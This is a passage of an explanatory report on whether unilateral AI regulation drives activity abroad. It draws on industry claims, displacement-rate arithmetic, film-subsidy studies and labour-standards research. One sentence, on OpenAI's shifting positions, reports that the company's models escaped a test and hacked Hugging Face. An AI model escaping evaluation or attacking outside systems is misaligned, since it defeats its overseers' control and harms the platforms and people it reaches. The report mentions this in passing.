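# Do unilateral limits on AI deployment drive activity to less restrictive jurisdictions?

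## What would count as an AI limit driving activity elsewhere?

Governments limit artificial intelligence (AI) by restricting the building of data centres, attaching conditions to the training or release of powerful models, or forbidding particular uses. A limit is unilateral when one country, state or bloc adopts it without waiting for others. Critics regularly object that the activity will continue elsewhere, so the jurisdiction will lose business without reducing the risk to the world. Lawyers call one version of this regulatory arbitrage, in which a company chooses a location because its rules are looser. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, study how companies and countries behave strategically in the international competition over AI rules. Displacement is broader than regulatory arbitrage and covers any activity that appears elsewhere because one jurisdiction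 limited it, whether or not a company moved.

### The claim and its critics

The strongest form of the claim is that a limit barely reduces total AI activity, because software is easy to move. A trained model is a file, and customers can use a service that runs on another continent. A developer facing a costly rule can do the same work in a place without the rule, and if it doesn't, a competitor there will. The jurisdiction with the limit would then lose jobs, tax revenue and its supervision of the people doing the work, and the danger would move to where safeguards are weaker. This holds only if most of the activity reappears elsewhere and the new location is less restrictive.

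OpenAI has made several versions of this argument. In March 2025 it cited China as a reason to spare it from copyright rules and from AI bills in the US states (Meyer 2025). If Chinese developers had unfettered access to data and American companies did not, the company wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over" (Insurance Journal 2025). In its economic blueprint for the European Union (EU), OpenAI warned that overly complex rules could push investment to less democratic regions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations*.

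In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but it never became law. Supporters said that without it, the United States would lose the AI race to China. Wooster (2026), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* that European digital rules weaken American firms and leave "a vacuum that China is well-positioned to fill". Chu (2026) reports in *New York becomes first state to freeze new AI data centers* that critics of the pause warned of lost jobs.

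Critics dispute the claim for different reasons. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, contends that investment flows toward regulated markets, and cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, who found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* notes that China has built an extensive framework for AI risks, so it may be a poor example of a lax destination. Toma (2026), in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, suggests that Europe's legal stability has become an attraction now that American politics has disrupted companies such as Anthropic, but doubts that regulation alone can make up for American computing power. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the US government could easily stop a leading developer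 from leaving.

OpenAI's position has changed since 2025. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says the company supports compatible standards across borders and mandatory national safety rules, provided that the rules avoid "driving innovation overseas". OpenAI still worries about displacement, but now treats it as a reason for careful drafting and coordination rather than a reason to have no rules.

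### What a limit applies to

A government can restrict the construction of data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs, or training, the long computation that produces a model. It can also set conditions on selling AI products, or on how employers and professionals use AI at work. Some of these activities can move much more easily than others, but how a rule is drafted often matters as much as which activity it covers.

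A territorial limit applies to what people do within a jurisdiction. A ban on building data centres is a clear example, because a builder can put up the same data centre across the border and serve the same customers from there. A market-based limit applies to whatever firms sell or people use in a jurisdiction, wherever it was made. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes one such limit, under which US federal agencies would ban frontier systems (those at the leading edge of capability) from government devices if they have not been evaluated. A developer could not avoid this ban by being based in Toronto or Singapore, because the ban applies to the customer.

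Rules on training usually apply by territory, since they govern computation done in a particular place. A legislature can extend their reach by also banning the sale of any model whose training broke them. Limits on AI at work are harder to classify because they affect employers and developers differently. The limit is territorial for an employer, who may avoid it by sending the work to an office abroad, but it also shrinks the market for the developer who sells to that employer. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, similarly argues that rules on use can heavily burden model development even though they don't apply directly to developers, because compliance costs deter customers from adopting the models. A developer cannot avoid that loss by moving, since the customers stay where they are.

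### How activity shifts, and when it only stops

People who warn that AI will "go abroad" may have any of four quite different events in mind.

- Relocation: an existing firm moves its headquarters, staff, computing or research, wholly or in part. A partial move can be slight. A company might register a head office in Europe and go on renting American data centres.
- Investment diversion: new projects or funding go elsewhere while existing operations stay. OpenAI's European warning was of this type. No office closes, so the loss is easy to miss and also easy to exaggerate.
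- Withholding: a firm does not offer a product in the jurisdiction with the limit, or offers it late. Wooster's example is Microsoft, which delayed its AI assistant in Europe because of uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest online platforms.
- Rival expansion: foreign competitors grow to fill the gap, although no firm has moved. Wooster's "vacuum" is a claim of this sort.

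Withholding an AI product from one place displaces activity only if something grows elsewhere in response, such as a foreign rival. If Europeans wait a year for an assistant that Americans already have, European use falls but American use stays the same.

Rival expansion counts as displacement only if it is larger than it would have been without the limit. Wooster cites a RAND study in which Chinese language models' share of the global market rose from 3 to 13 percent in the two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. This growth does not by itself show displacement, because R1 was cheap and capable and the largest gains came in developing countries, which EU rules do not govern.

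A limit can end an activity without moving it elsewhere, as when a company cancels a project and nobody anywhere starts a similar one. In a speech that Abiri quotes, Vice President J. D. Vance told the 2025 AI summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Opponents of a rule often predict both that it will end an industry and that it will drive the industry abroad, but these are different outcomes. If the activity ends, the country may have lost something valuable, but the activity has not escaped the rule. A government that restricts a dangerous practice may want the practice to end everywhere.

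### The displacement rate

The displacement rate puts a number on the difference:

displacement rate = increase elsewhere caused by the limit ÷ reduction at home

Suppose a limit cuts some activity by 100 units at home, and that cut causes 30 units to appear abroad. The rate is 30 ÷ 100, or 30%, and the world total falls by 70 units. In general, the net cut equals the cut at home multiplied by one minus the rate, so at a rate of 100% the activity moves abroad and the world total stays the same.

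The rate can exceed 100% if the move triggers extra growth, for example because a foreign government subsidises the newcomers and others follow them. It can be negative if other governments copy the limit, or if foreign firms cut back to keep selling in the regulated market.

The displacement rate counts units of activity, but some units do more harm than others. If each of the 30 units abroad carries twice the risk of a unit at home because safeguards there are weaker, the limit removes 100 units of risk at home and adds 60 abroad, a net reduction of 40. At three times the risk, the net reduction is 10. At four times, the limit adds more risk than it removes, even though the displacement rate is still 30%. A rate well below 100% therefore refutes the claim that limits achieve nothing, but it doesn't show whether a particular limit is worth having.

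### When a firm would move

For a firm that already operates in the jurisdiction, the choice comes down to an inequality. The firm moves if

compliance cost saved > cost of moving + lost sales + lost cluster benefits

Each term covers the same period of years, and "lost sales" means lost profit, not lost revenue. Cluster benefits, which economists call agglomeration, are the gains firms get from being near workers, investors, suppliers and other firms in their industry.

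Suppose a firm would spend $100 million over five years to comply with a territorial limit. Moving would cost it $60 million, and being far from its cluster would cost another $30 million. It would lose no sales because it could still sell to its old customers from abroad. The firm would therefore move, for a net saving of $10 million.

Suppose instead that the limit is market-based and the firm would earn $400 million in profit from that market over the same years. If it moves and keeps selling there, it still has to comply, so it pays $90 million to move and saves nothing. If it gives up the market, it saves $100 million in compliance costs but loses $400 million in profit. The firm therefore stays and complies. If the market were worth only $50 million, the firm would stop selling there, but it would have no reason to move its staff, because withholding the product is enough to avoid the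 compliance cost.

Wooster reports that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours, the equivalent of 355 full-time engineers for a year, on complying with the Digital Markets Act. Wooster uses the figure to show how burdensome European rules are, but it also illustrates how a market-based limit affects the left side of the inequality. Meta had to do this work even though its headquarters are in California.

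Locating elsewhere costs less for a new project than for an existing one, because there are no offices to close or staff to transfer. If complying with the territorial limit cost only $50 million, the existing firm would stay, because leaving would cost it $90 million. A firm planning a comparable new project would locate it elsewhere, because it would give up only the $30 million in cluster benefits. Investment diversion can therefore occur under regulation that leads no established firm to leave.

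How hard it is to move also depends on governments. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* lists what a leading developer would have to take with it to escape American control: chips, employees, money and intellectual property. If the US government forbids the export of any of these, no plausible saving on compliance would make the move worthwhile.

### Measuring the effect

A fall in activity after a new rule is weak evidence that the rule caused it, since interest rates or chip prices may have changed, or a new technology may have arrived, in the same year. Researchers often address this with difference-in-differences, in which they take the change in the place that adopted the rule and subtract the change over the same period in similar places that did not. The method assumes that, without the rule, activity in both would have followed parallel trends.

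Displacement can make the method overstate how much activity a limit costs the state that adopts it. Suppose two neighbouring states each start 100 data centre projects a year. State A adopts a limit and falls to 80. Of the 20 lost projects, 15 go to state B, which rises to 115. A researcher who uses B as the comparison subtracts B's change of +15 from A's change of −20 and reports an effect of −35. A actually lost 20 projects because of the limit. The calculation counts the 15 displaced projects twice because it assumes that A would also have grown by 15 without the limit.

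Statisticians call B a contaminated comparison group. If A and B are the same size, the measured gap equals A's true loss multiplied by one plus the share of that loss that moved to B, so here it is 20 × 1.75 = 35. The gap would also be 35 if A lost 35 projects and none moved to B, or if A lost 17.5 and all of them did. A large gap between a strict place and a lax one is therefore not enough to tell how much activity moved.

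Researchers usually address this by adding a third group of places, similar to A and B but unlikely to receive what A loses. If the number of projects there holds steady at 100, they can tell that A lost 20 and B gained 15, a displacement rate of 75%. Such a group is hard to find for large AI developers, because few countries can host them and the developers might move to most of those that can.

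Limits based on where a product is sold can bias the estimate the other way. When the EU regulates products, American firms that sell in Europe also bear part of the cost. Comparing European firms with American ones then understates the rule's effect, because the rule affects both groups.

### Why threats to leave are weak evidence

Much of the public case for displacement consists of companies saying they might leave. A company can easily issue such a warning, and it benefits if the warning softens the rule, whether or not it plans to move. The warnings are therefore weak evidence that a company will leave.

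In May 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company might leave the EU if its regulations proved too burdensome. OpenAI has since published a governance framework that explains how its practices align with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and with California's frontier AI law, SB 53. In August 2026, after its own models had escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the company asked California to make SB 53 stricter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, says OpenAI had opposed the law, while Lehane lists it among those the company has supported. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes the industry's policy promises as "fickle", and Altman's statement about leaving the EU seems to have been no firmer.

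Another weakness of third-party warnings is that they tend to combine several causes. In October 2026, the regional head of Amazon's cloud business said that European startups were considering relocation because of regulation, a shortage of funding and gaps in workforce skills (Yasmin and Sophia, 2026, *Europe risks startup exodus as regulation, funding and skill gaps hamper AI*). Even if all those startups left, repealing the rules might have kept only some of them.

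Costly actions, such as a lease abroad, a transfer of staff or a cancelled building permit, are better evidence. The absence of departures can also mislead. In January 2026, OpenAI welcomed steps by the European Commission to ease compliance timelines for local companies (OpenAI, 2026). When a government relaxes a rule after hearing that firms will leave, and the firms then stay, nobody learns whether they would have left under the original rule.

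## What does film production show about work that moves easily?

Researchers can count the film shoots that producers move, for example from Los Angeles to Vancouver, so film gives better evidence than a company's warning that it might leave. Film should also be one of the easiest activities to displace, because crews can shoot most scenes almost anywhere and producers have little equipment to leave behind. Producers hire for one project at a time, usually flying in the director and main actors and recruiting camera operators and extras locally. Button (2019), in *Do Tax Incentives Affect Business Location and Economic Development?*, calls filming "footloose" and treats it as a "most likely" case. If generous subsidies cannot move film crews, similar incentives probably won't move industries with factories and permanent staff.

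Since 2009, a typical US state film incentive programme has refunded 20 to 30% of "qualified" spending, which can include wages, set construction, equipment and lodging but not advertising. Production companies often owe little tax in the state where they film, so most states either pay out unused tax credits in cash or let the company sell them to another taxpayer. At the peak in July 2009, 39 states and the District of Columbia had such programmes.

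A subsidy elsewhere and a limit at home both make staying relatively more expensive. Suppose a series costs $20 million to film in either of two states. If one state refunds $5 million, filming in the other costs $5 million more, the same gap that a $5 million compliance cost there would create. Film subsidies can therefore give a rough idea of how strongly mobile work responds to cost, even though they aren't limits.

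### How production left California

Canadian provinces were among the first governments to subsidise filming. Most US states followed between 2005 and 2009, according to Gersema, writing for the University of Southern California. California responded in 2009 with a credit worth $100 million a year and raised the annual cap to $330 million in 2015. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2014), which advises the state on its budget, had warned in a review of the first credit that matching other places' subsidies "could be very expensive".

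California's share of US film employment still fell, from over 54% in 2010 to 46% in 2023, according to a February 2025 budget analysis by the Legislative Analyst's Office. But the number of film workers in the state held fairly steady over the last two decades, so much of the decline in share came from growth elsewhere. That looks more like investment diversion than relocation. The studios stayed in Los Angeles and placed new shoots in other states and countries.

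More recently, production and employment have fallen in absolute terms. A Los Angeles County analysis found that theatrical film production fell 52% between 2019 and 2025, and that entertainment employment fell by more than a third from its peak (Hall, 2026, *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis*). A union study found that Hollywood now spends more than half of its film budgets outside the United States (Fuster, 2026, *Hollywood Spends More Than Half of Its Film Budgets Outside the US*). The industry has been lobbying for a federal tax credit, but the bill had stalled in Congress by mid-November 2026 (Fuster, 2026, *Lawmakers Scramble to Pass US Film Tax Credit After Midterms*).

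California raised its own film tax credit from $330 million to $750 million a year in 2025 through a budget bill, according to *$750 Million Film Tax Credit Funding Moves Forward* (2025), from the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur. A companion measure opened the programme to more kinds of television. Particle.news reported in *California Lawmakers Approve $750 Million Annual Film and TV Tax Credit Program* that this measure would also raise the basic rate to 35%.

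Filming in Los Angeles has kept falling since then, though more slowly. FilmLA, the nonprofit that coordinates local film permits, counts shoot days, each of which is a day of permitted on-location filming by one crew. FilmLA's *Rising California Film & TV Tax Credit Productions Signal Growing Industry Momentum* (2026) reports 19,694 shoot days in 2025, 16.1% fewer than in 2024. There were 5,121 in the first quarter of 2026 (Los Angeles Mayor's Office (2026)), 4,711 in the second (FilmLA's *California Film Tax Incentives Continue to Create Job Opportunities in Scripted Production* (2026)), and 4,171 in the third. The total for those nine months was about 7% below the same months of 2025.

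The credit seems to have brought some productions back. Subsidised film and TV projects logged 505 shoot days in the third quarter, up from 242 a year earlier, and made up 40.3% of scripted on-location filming, according to *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%* (2026). The CBS drama "Tracker" moved from British Columbia to Los Angeles, and its showrunner said the incentive made this possible. Television comedy filming, which benefited from wider eligibility, rose from 79 shoot days to 192. Filming of commercials, which cannot receive the credit, fell 15.9%.

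The results for television drama are less encouraging. Subsidised drama rose from 112 days to 244, but total drama fell from 545 to 494, so unsubsidised drama fell from 433 to 250. Some of the unsubsidised series may have ended or left, but others may have stayed in Los Angeles and started receiving the credit, in which case the state is paying for filming it already had.

Some of the filming that Los Angeles lost did not move elsewhere. Reality television filmed 52.2% fewer days there in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and US premieres of unscripted series have fallen by a third since 2022, according to research by the firm Luminate cited by SHOOTonline. *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3* (Fuster, 2026) also notes a decline in production spending internationally.

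### Button's comparison of US states

To separate the effect of subsidies from changes like these, Button built a database of state film incentives from 1976 to 2017 and matched it to filming locations from two sources. The Internet Movie Database (IMDb), which users contribute to, supplied about 16,000 TV series and 60,000 feature films. Studio System, which industry professionals maintain, supplied 1,563 series and 8,968 films. Data on jobs, wages and businesses came from official sources, the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages and County Business Patterns.

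Button used difference-in-differences, comparing states that adopted an incentive with states that had not, or had not yet. Because some adopting states may already have been gaining productions, Button also ran a version that allows for each state's earlier trend.

Button found that TV series filming rose by 6.3 to 55.4% after adoption, or by 0.67 to 1.50 series in an average adopting state. The range is wide mainly because the two databases give different results. In IMDb, the estimated increase was 34% without adjusting for earlier trends and about 6% with the adjustment, and the smaller figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In Studio System, the increases were 55% and 38%, both statistically significant. The average state had few series to begin with, 10.4 a year in IMDb and 2.7 in Studio System, so even a large percentage increase meant few additional series.

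The increase grew slowly and was strongest about twelve years after adoption. States with a medium or large film industry gained the most. Fourteen states had repealed their incentives by the end of 2017, and in the Studio System data they had no more TV filming than states without incentives. The IMDb data gave weak evidence that some of the increase lasted.

Button found little effect on feature films. IMDb data showed no effect, and Studio System data showed a rise of at most 7.9%, which shrank once Button accounted for earlier trends. Even a 13.5% rise, the top of the confidence interval, would mean one extra film every two and a half years in an average state.

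Button suggests that TV series respond more to subsidies than films do because series run longer and cost more in total. A producer new to a state has to learn its subsidy rules, scout locations, and find crew and suppliers. A series can spread that expense over several seasons, but a film has to recover it from one shoot. The cost of moving therefore seems to keep many productions where they are, even in this unusually mobile industry.

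### Why more filming did not mean more jobs

Button found no meaningful effect on film industry employment, wages or the number of businesses. The most favourable estimate was an 8.4% rise in employment, or 146 jobs in an average adopting state, and the second official source showed no increase. Caterers, hotels and costume rental firms did not clearly benefit either.

The employment data omit contract workers, who are common in film, but Button argues that they are too few to change the result. Louisiana and New Mexico, often cited as successes, had between 3.8 and 6.7 employee jobs for each contract job. Button's earlier study of those two states also found no significant effect on film employment. Louisiana spent $446.9 million on its incentive between fiscal years 2004 and 2009, and New Mexico spent $152.6 million. Even if the incentives had caused all the job growth that Button counted,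 each job would have cost Louisiana $67,757 and New Mexico $48,002.

Michael Thom, a public policy researcher at USC, reached similar conclusions in several studies. In the first, a 2018 study of state programmes across the country, he found that refundable credits had a small, temporary effect on wages and none on job growth, while transferable credits had a trivial effect on jobs and none on wages. In a second study, using California data from 1991 to 2016, he found that employment responded little or not at all to higher spending on incentives. Thom summarises both studies for the Mackinac Center (2026), a think tank that opposes film subsidies.

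The Motion Picture Association, which represents the studios and so has an interest in defending the subsidies, criticised the data and model in Thom's first study and objected that it left out subsidies in Canada and the United Kingdom. *Do State Corporate Tax Incentives Create Jobs?* (Thom, 2019) examined programmes in over thirty states and again found mostly no statistically significant effect on employment. It also included foreign competition, and USC reports that the Canadian and British programmes had not affected US film employment either.

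Shoots could still be moving in response to subsidies, despite these results. A series that films in New Mexico for a few months may bring its senior staff with it and employ local people only briefly. Thom's studies are therefore good evidence that subsidies rarely build a permanent industry, but weaker evidence on whether they move filming. A government worried about losing oversight of an activity would need to look at different measures from one worried about losing jobs.

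### What happened to the projects California turned down

California's first film tax credit programme came close to an experiment on where productions film, because demand far exceeded the money available and the state chose among applicants largely by lottery. In *California's First Film Tax Credit Program* (2016), the Legislative Analyst's Office traced 199 projects from 2011 to 2013 that applied, received no credit and still went ahead. Sixty-six of them, or 33%, filmed in California. Another 115 filmed elsewhere, including 20 in British Columbia, 18 in Georgia and 13 in Louisiana. The office could not establish where the other 18 were made.

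The office estimated from these data that about a third of the projects that received credits would have filmed in California without them. The share was close to half for independent feature films and only 13% for independent television movies. The projects that would have filmed there anyway accounted for about a quarter of the spending, because the projects most likely to stay tended to have smaller budgets.

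Later counts are similar. The *California Film and TV Tax Credit Program Economic Impact Study* (2022), from the Los Angeles County Economic Development Corporation (LAEDC), reports that 157 of 312 unsuccessful applicants (50%) left for another state between 2015 and 2020. A California Legislature bill analysis cites a report in which the state film commission counted 39 of 66 (59%). The Legislative Analyst's Office thinks LAEDC very likely overstated the benefit to the state budget, but its criticism does not concern the count of departures.

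The lottery also allows a rough estimate of the displacement rate. The office found that projects offered a credit at the first allocation were about 5% more likely to be made anywhere. So if 105 projects would go ahead in California with credits, 100 would go ahead without them, 33 in California and 67 elsewhere (counting those with unknown locations as departures). California would lose 72 projects and other places would gain 67, so the displacement rate is 67 ÷ 72, or 93%. The 5% estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect, in which case the rate would be 100%.

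That rate cannot be used to show that nearly all filming leaves when costs rise, because it does not measure how much filming California loses and because applicants to the programme were unusually likely to be considering other locations. In 2025 the Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that the credit added about $1.5 billion a year to a $54.4 billion industry, or just under 3%. The credit's budget was capped at the time, so a larger credit would presumably have added more.

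### Converting a subsidy into a cost

To apply the film results to limits on AI deployment, we need to know how much activity moves for each percentage point of cost. If a 25% subsidy raises TV filming by 6.3 to 55.4%, dividing by 25 gives 0.25 to 2.2% of activity for each point. On that basis, a rule that added 10% to costs would move 2.5 to 22% of the activity.

The 25% figure is probably too high, because subsidies apply to only part of what a production spends. California's first programme offered 20 or 25% of qualified spending, but it excluded payments to writers, directors and the main cast. The Legislative Analyst's Office counted $447 million in credits for completed projects that spent about $3.7 billion in the state, so the credit was worth about 12% of that spending. Many other programmes are less restrictive, so a typical subsidy probably lies between 12 and 25% of total cost.

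| Change in filming after a state adopts a subsidy (Button) | Change per point, if the subsidy is worth 25% of cost | Change per point, if it is worth 12% |
|---|---|---|
| TV series, lowest estimate: 6.3% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| TV series, highest estimate: 55.4% | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| Feature films, highest estimate: 7.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The division is also valid only if each point of subsidy has the same effect, which Button's data do not support. States with higher subsidy rates did not clearly attract more filming than states with lower ones. Producers may not move for subsidies below some threshold, or state programmes may differ in ways too complicated for a single rate to capture.

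Button's percentages could overstate the response if subsidised states took productions from the states in the comparison group, because each move would be counted twice. To check for this, Button tested whether incentives in nearby states reduced a state's filming, compared states only with others in the same region, and left out California and New York, where most filming takes place. None of these checks meaningfully changed the main results. If anything, states seemed to gain TV filming when their neighbours also had incentives. Double counting is therefore probably not a large problem, although Button does not regard the tests as conclusive.

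The percentages may also understate the response because states' subsidies offset one another. If every state offers 25%, a producer saves nothing by choosing one over another, and a new subsidy may only stop a state from falling behind. Button found in one of the two databases that TV filming responded more to subsidies that states had adopted early, when fewer rivals had them. If one country imposed an AI limit and others did not, the resulting cost difference would not be offset in this way.

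The percentages also measure growth in the places that gain filming, whereas a country considering an AI limit is in California's position, as the place that could lose activity. In the Studio System data, 1.5 extra series is a 55% increase for an average adopting state but less than 2% of California's average of 95 series a year. However, a limit at home makes every other location more attractive by comparison, so modest gains in many places can add up to a large loss. If 39 states each took 1.5 series from California, it would lose 58, though this is an extreme case because subsidised states also take productions from one another.

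For these reasons, 0.25 to 2.2% per point is best treated as a starting range for project-based work that is already easy to move. The effect could be larger than this range, or well below it for activities that are expensive to move.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

A limit that only adds a known cost can change the cost difference between two places as much as a subsidy does, but it pushes activity away rather than attracting it, and firms may respond differently. A producer can ignore a subsidy in Georgia, and many probably do, because applying takes effort and the money may run out. Firms cannot ignore a binding limit in the same way, so more of them may compare locations. A limit may also give them a reason to find cheaper ways to comply, which a subsidy in another state does not. An outright ban is even harder to compare with a subsidy, because it makes an activity illegal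 rather than more expensive. Union rules on the use of AI in filmmaking would be a closer parallel in this respect, since they are limits.

The second difference is that a shoot is temporary. The crew goes home after a few weeks or months, and the studio doesn't have to move its offices. Even when filming leaves California, much of the writing and editing stays. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that about 8% of spending by subsidised projects, mainly on scripts and post-production, would have taken place in California wherever they were filmed. Button (2014) similarly writes in *Can Motion Picture Production Incentives Create a Local Film Industry?* that filmmakers regard most locations as interchangeable, but that the benefits of being near other firms strongly influence where production companies settle.

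An AI laboratory is more like the production company than the shoot. It employs permanent researchers, and moving them would mean moving their families and giving up the advantages of the local industry cluster. The closest AI equivalent of a shoot is a training run on rented computers, which a developer can place in another country for a few months while its staff stay where they are. A data centre falls between the two, because its owner can choose among many sites before construction but cannot easily move the building or its power supply afterwards. Film evidence is therefore more useful for predicting where developers will place their next training run or data centre than whether an established company will relocate.

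Where a producer shoots a film has no effect on where cinemas can show it. A series filmed in Vancouver reaches the same American viewers as one filmed in Los Angeles, so the producer gets the subsidy without losing the audience. An AI developer would be in the same position under a territorial limit on training if it could still sell the model at home, but not under a market-based limit.

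## Do stricter labour standards shift trade and investment?

Labour standards resemble AI limits more closely than film subsidies do, because they restrict what employers may do. Most are also territorial, so a clothing company that moves its sewing from Bangladesh to Cambodia escapes Bangladeshi safety rules and can usually go on supplying the same shops in Europe. If territorial limits generally drive business away, countries with strict labour standards should export less and attract less foreign direct investment (FDI), which gives a firm lasting control of a business in another country.

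Economists have tested both predictions since the 1990s, and their results appear to conflict, partly because they studied different rules. Most studies of core labour rights find that weak protection does not attract investors. These rights include the freedom to form unions and bargain collectively, bans on forced and child labour, and protection against discrimination. Several studies of dismissal rules, such as notice periods and severance pay, find that investors prefer looser ones. These rules directly raise the cost of employing people.

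Governments may also weaken their rules in response to one another in order to attract or keep business, which economists call a race to the bottom. This can happen even if little investment moves, so it needs separate evidence.

### Core rights

In 1996 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compared countries' trade with their workers' freedom to form unions. It found no evidence that countries with low standards exported more, and it concluded from a review of other research that core labour rights were not an important factor in investors' decisions. Dehejia and Samy (2002), in *Trade and Labour Standards*, point out that the OECD relied on plots rather than regressions. It therefore could not separate the effect of labour rights from the effects of other differences between countries.

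By contrast, the economist J. S. Mah found in a 1997 study of 45 developing countries that those that had ratified the International Labour Organization's conventions on union rights, collective bargaining and discrimination exported less relative to the size of their economies. Dehejia and Samy got similar results with newer data when they tested one convention at a time, but most of the effects faded when they tested all the core conventions together. They also doubt that ratification is a good measure of labour standards, because governments sign these conventions knowing they are not binding.

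Dehejia and Samy then tried more practical measures in samples of 18 to 39 developing countries. A 1% longer legal working week went with exports 1.2 to 1.4% lower as a share of the economy, which suggests that strict standards help exports. But 1% more paid leave went with exports 0.2 to 0.4% lower, which suggests the opposite. Union membership and workplace injuries made no clear difference.

The study's analysis of FDI covered inflows to as many as 46 developing countries in 1996. The size of a country's economy and its growth rate explained 77% of the variation, and none of the labour measures added had a statistically significant effect. This is weaker evidence than it sounds that labour standards don't affect FDI, because some of the estimates are very imprecise. For a 10% longer working week, the range within two standard errors of the estimate runs from a fall in FDI of about 55%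 to a rise of almost 40%.

In 1996, the economist Dani Rodrik found that stricter standards raised labour costs after accounting for productivity. But the standards had little influence on what countries traded, which depended mostly on their supplies of labour, capital and other resources. Countries with weak democratic rights or a child labour problem attracted less foreign direct investment.

Like Rodrik, most later studies did not find that weak labour rights attract investment. Kamata (2020) reviews several of them in *Labor Market Flexibility and Inward Foreign Direct Investment*. David Kucera found in 2002 that countries with stronger union and bargaining rights tended to receive more FDI, and Layna Mosley and Saika Uno found the same for developing countries in 2007. Two other studies, from 2006 and 2010, found no significant relationship.

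The positive results make it unlikely that repressing unions is a major attraction for foreign firms in general. They don't show that a government could attract factories by strengthening union rights, because they come from comparisons between countries, and a country that protects unions may also have better courts and roads.

### Why weak rights might not attract investors

Weak labour standards undermine skills that some firms need. When children work in factories instead of attending school, the country has fewer people ten years later who can run a modern production line. The OECD also considered whether some standards motivate workers and improve production, which would offset part of the standards' cost.

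Investors may also see labour rights as a sign of how a government behaves in general. A government that jails union leaders may be just as willing to seize a foreign company's property. Workers who cannot bargain may also strike without warning. Kamata suggests that firms may prefer countries with sound social institutions, even when these include stricter labour rules.

Reputation matters most to companies that sell directly to the public. If consumers will pay more for goods from a country that treats workers well, a clothing brand can recover some of the extra cost. A maker of industrial valves probably can't, because few consumers have heard of it.

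Some buyers leave when a government tightens safety rules. After the Rana Plaza clothing factory in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing 1,136 workers, the authorities enforced safety rules more strictly. *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards* (Im and McLaren, 2023) cites a news report that Western companies then placed orders in Vietnam, Indonesia and Cambodia instead. The companies may have left because of the cost of stricter enforcement or because of the scandal, and a news report is not enough evidence to separate the two effects.

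### Dismissal rules and the cost of employing people

Firms have less to gain from rules that make dismissal expensive. A company entering a new market doesn't know whether the venture will succeed, and severance pay raises the cost of failure.

Olney (2013), in *A race to the bottom*, found that weaker employment protection led to more foreign direct investment. He compared the rules in 26 OECD countries with the sales of American-owned businesses there. The more mobile kinds of investment responded more strongly, which makes sense because some investors have little choice of location. A supermarket chain that wants French customers has to open shops in France, however strict French dismissal law is. But a manufacturer of car parts for export can choose among several countries with similar wages and roads, so a modest difference in employment costs may determine where it invests.

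Kamata used a model based on Olney's to study 51 countries from 1985 to 2015. He tested whether changes in the strictness of a country's dismissal rules, which the OECD scores from 0 to 6, were associated with changes in its stock of foreign direct investment (FDI) a year later. The model controlled for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all of them in the same year. In the main estimate, a 1% lower strictness score was associated with 1.2% more FDI. A typical difference between countries (one standard deviation, or 38% of the average score) would correspond to 46% more FDI.

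Two other methods gave 0.46% and 3.47%. The lower figure covers only the first year's response. In the same calculation, about three quarters of any change in FDI carried over into the following year, so the response would eventually build up to about 1.8%. The higher figure uses only the variation in dismissal rules that union membership and bargaining coverage predict. That method works only if unions affect foreign investment solely through dismissal rules. This is hard to believe, since unions also bargain over wages and call strikes, so the main estimate is more credible than the highest one.

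The relationship came mainly from 24 countries that had belonged to the OECD since at least 1985. In the other 27, the estimate was only 0.29%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Many studies of core rights used developing countries, which may partly explain why they found no harm to investment. Where the authorities often ignore the law, investors may learn little from a change in the statute.

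*Foreign Direct Investment and Labor Market Flexibility in Host and Source Countries* (Kamata, 2023) repeated the analysis for investment between pairs of countries from 2003 to 2019, using four measures of how easily firms can hire and dismiss workers.

| Measure in the country receiving investment | Change | Effect on its stock of FDI |
|---|---|---|
| OECD score for dismissal rules | One point stricter | −23.6% |
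| Survey: labour regulations do not hinder business | One standard deviation looser | +14.4% |
| Survey: firms can hire and fire flexibly | One standard deviation looser | +13.4% |
| Weeks of salary owed to a redundant worker | Any | No effect found |

The 2020 estimate would imply a fall of about 36% for the same one-point tightening from the average score, so the newer data suggest a smaller response. The redundancy figure is the most direct measure of cost. It made no difference to the stock of FDI, although lower redundancy costs were associated with larger new inflows. The survey answers may partly reflect executives' general views of the economy.

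The host country's own labour rules mattered more for its stock of foreign direct investment than how they compared with rules in the investor's home country. This pattern would make sense if most investors had already decided to expand abroad and were choosing among hosts. In that case, investment would be diverted between hosts rather than relocated from the home country.

Researchers have also seen firms shift existing production. South Korea raised its minimum wage sharply in 2017 and 2018. A study that Im and McLaren cite found that Korean companies with foreign subsidiaries then cut staff at home and moved some of the work to subsidiaries elsewhere in East Asia, but not to those on other continents. These companies could move work at low cost because they already had operations abroad.

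None of the FDI studies gives a displacement rate. They measure how much less investment a strict country receives, but not where the lost investment went, and local firms may have taken over some of the business. FDI also includes purchases of existing companies, which can change the owner without changing what the workers do. And if investors move from strict countries to lax ones in the same sample, a comparison of the two groups counts those moves twice, as in the example of the two neighbouring states.

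### When strict rules keep firms at home

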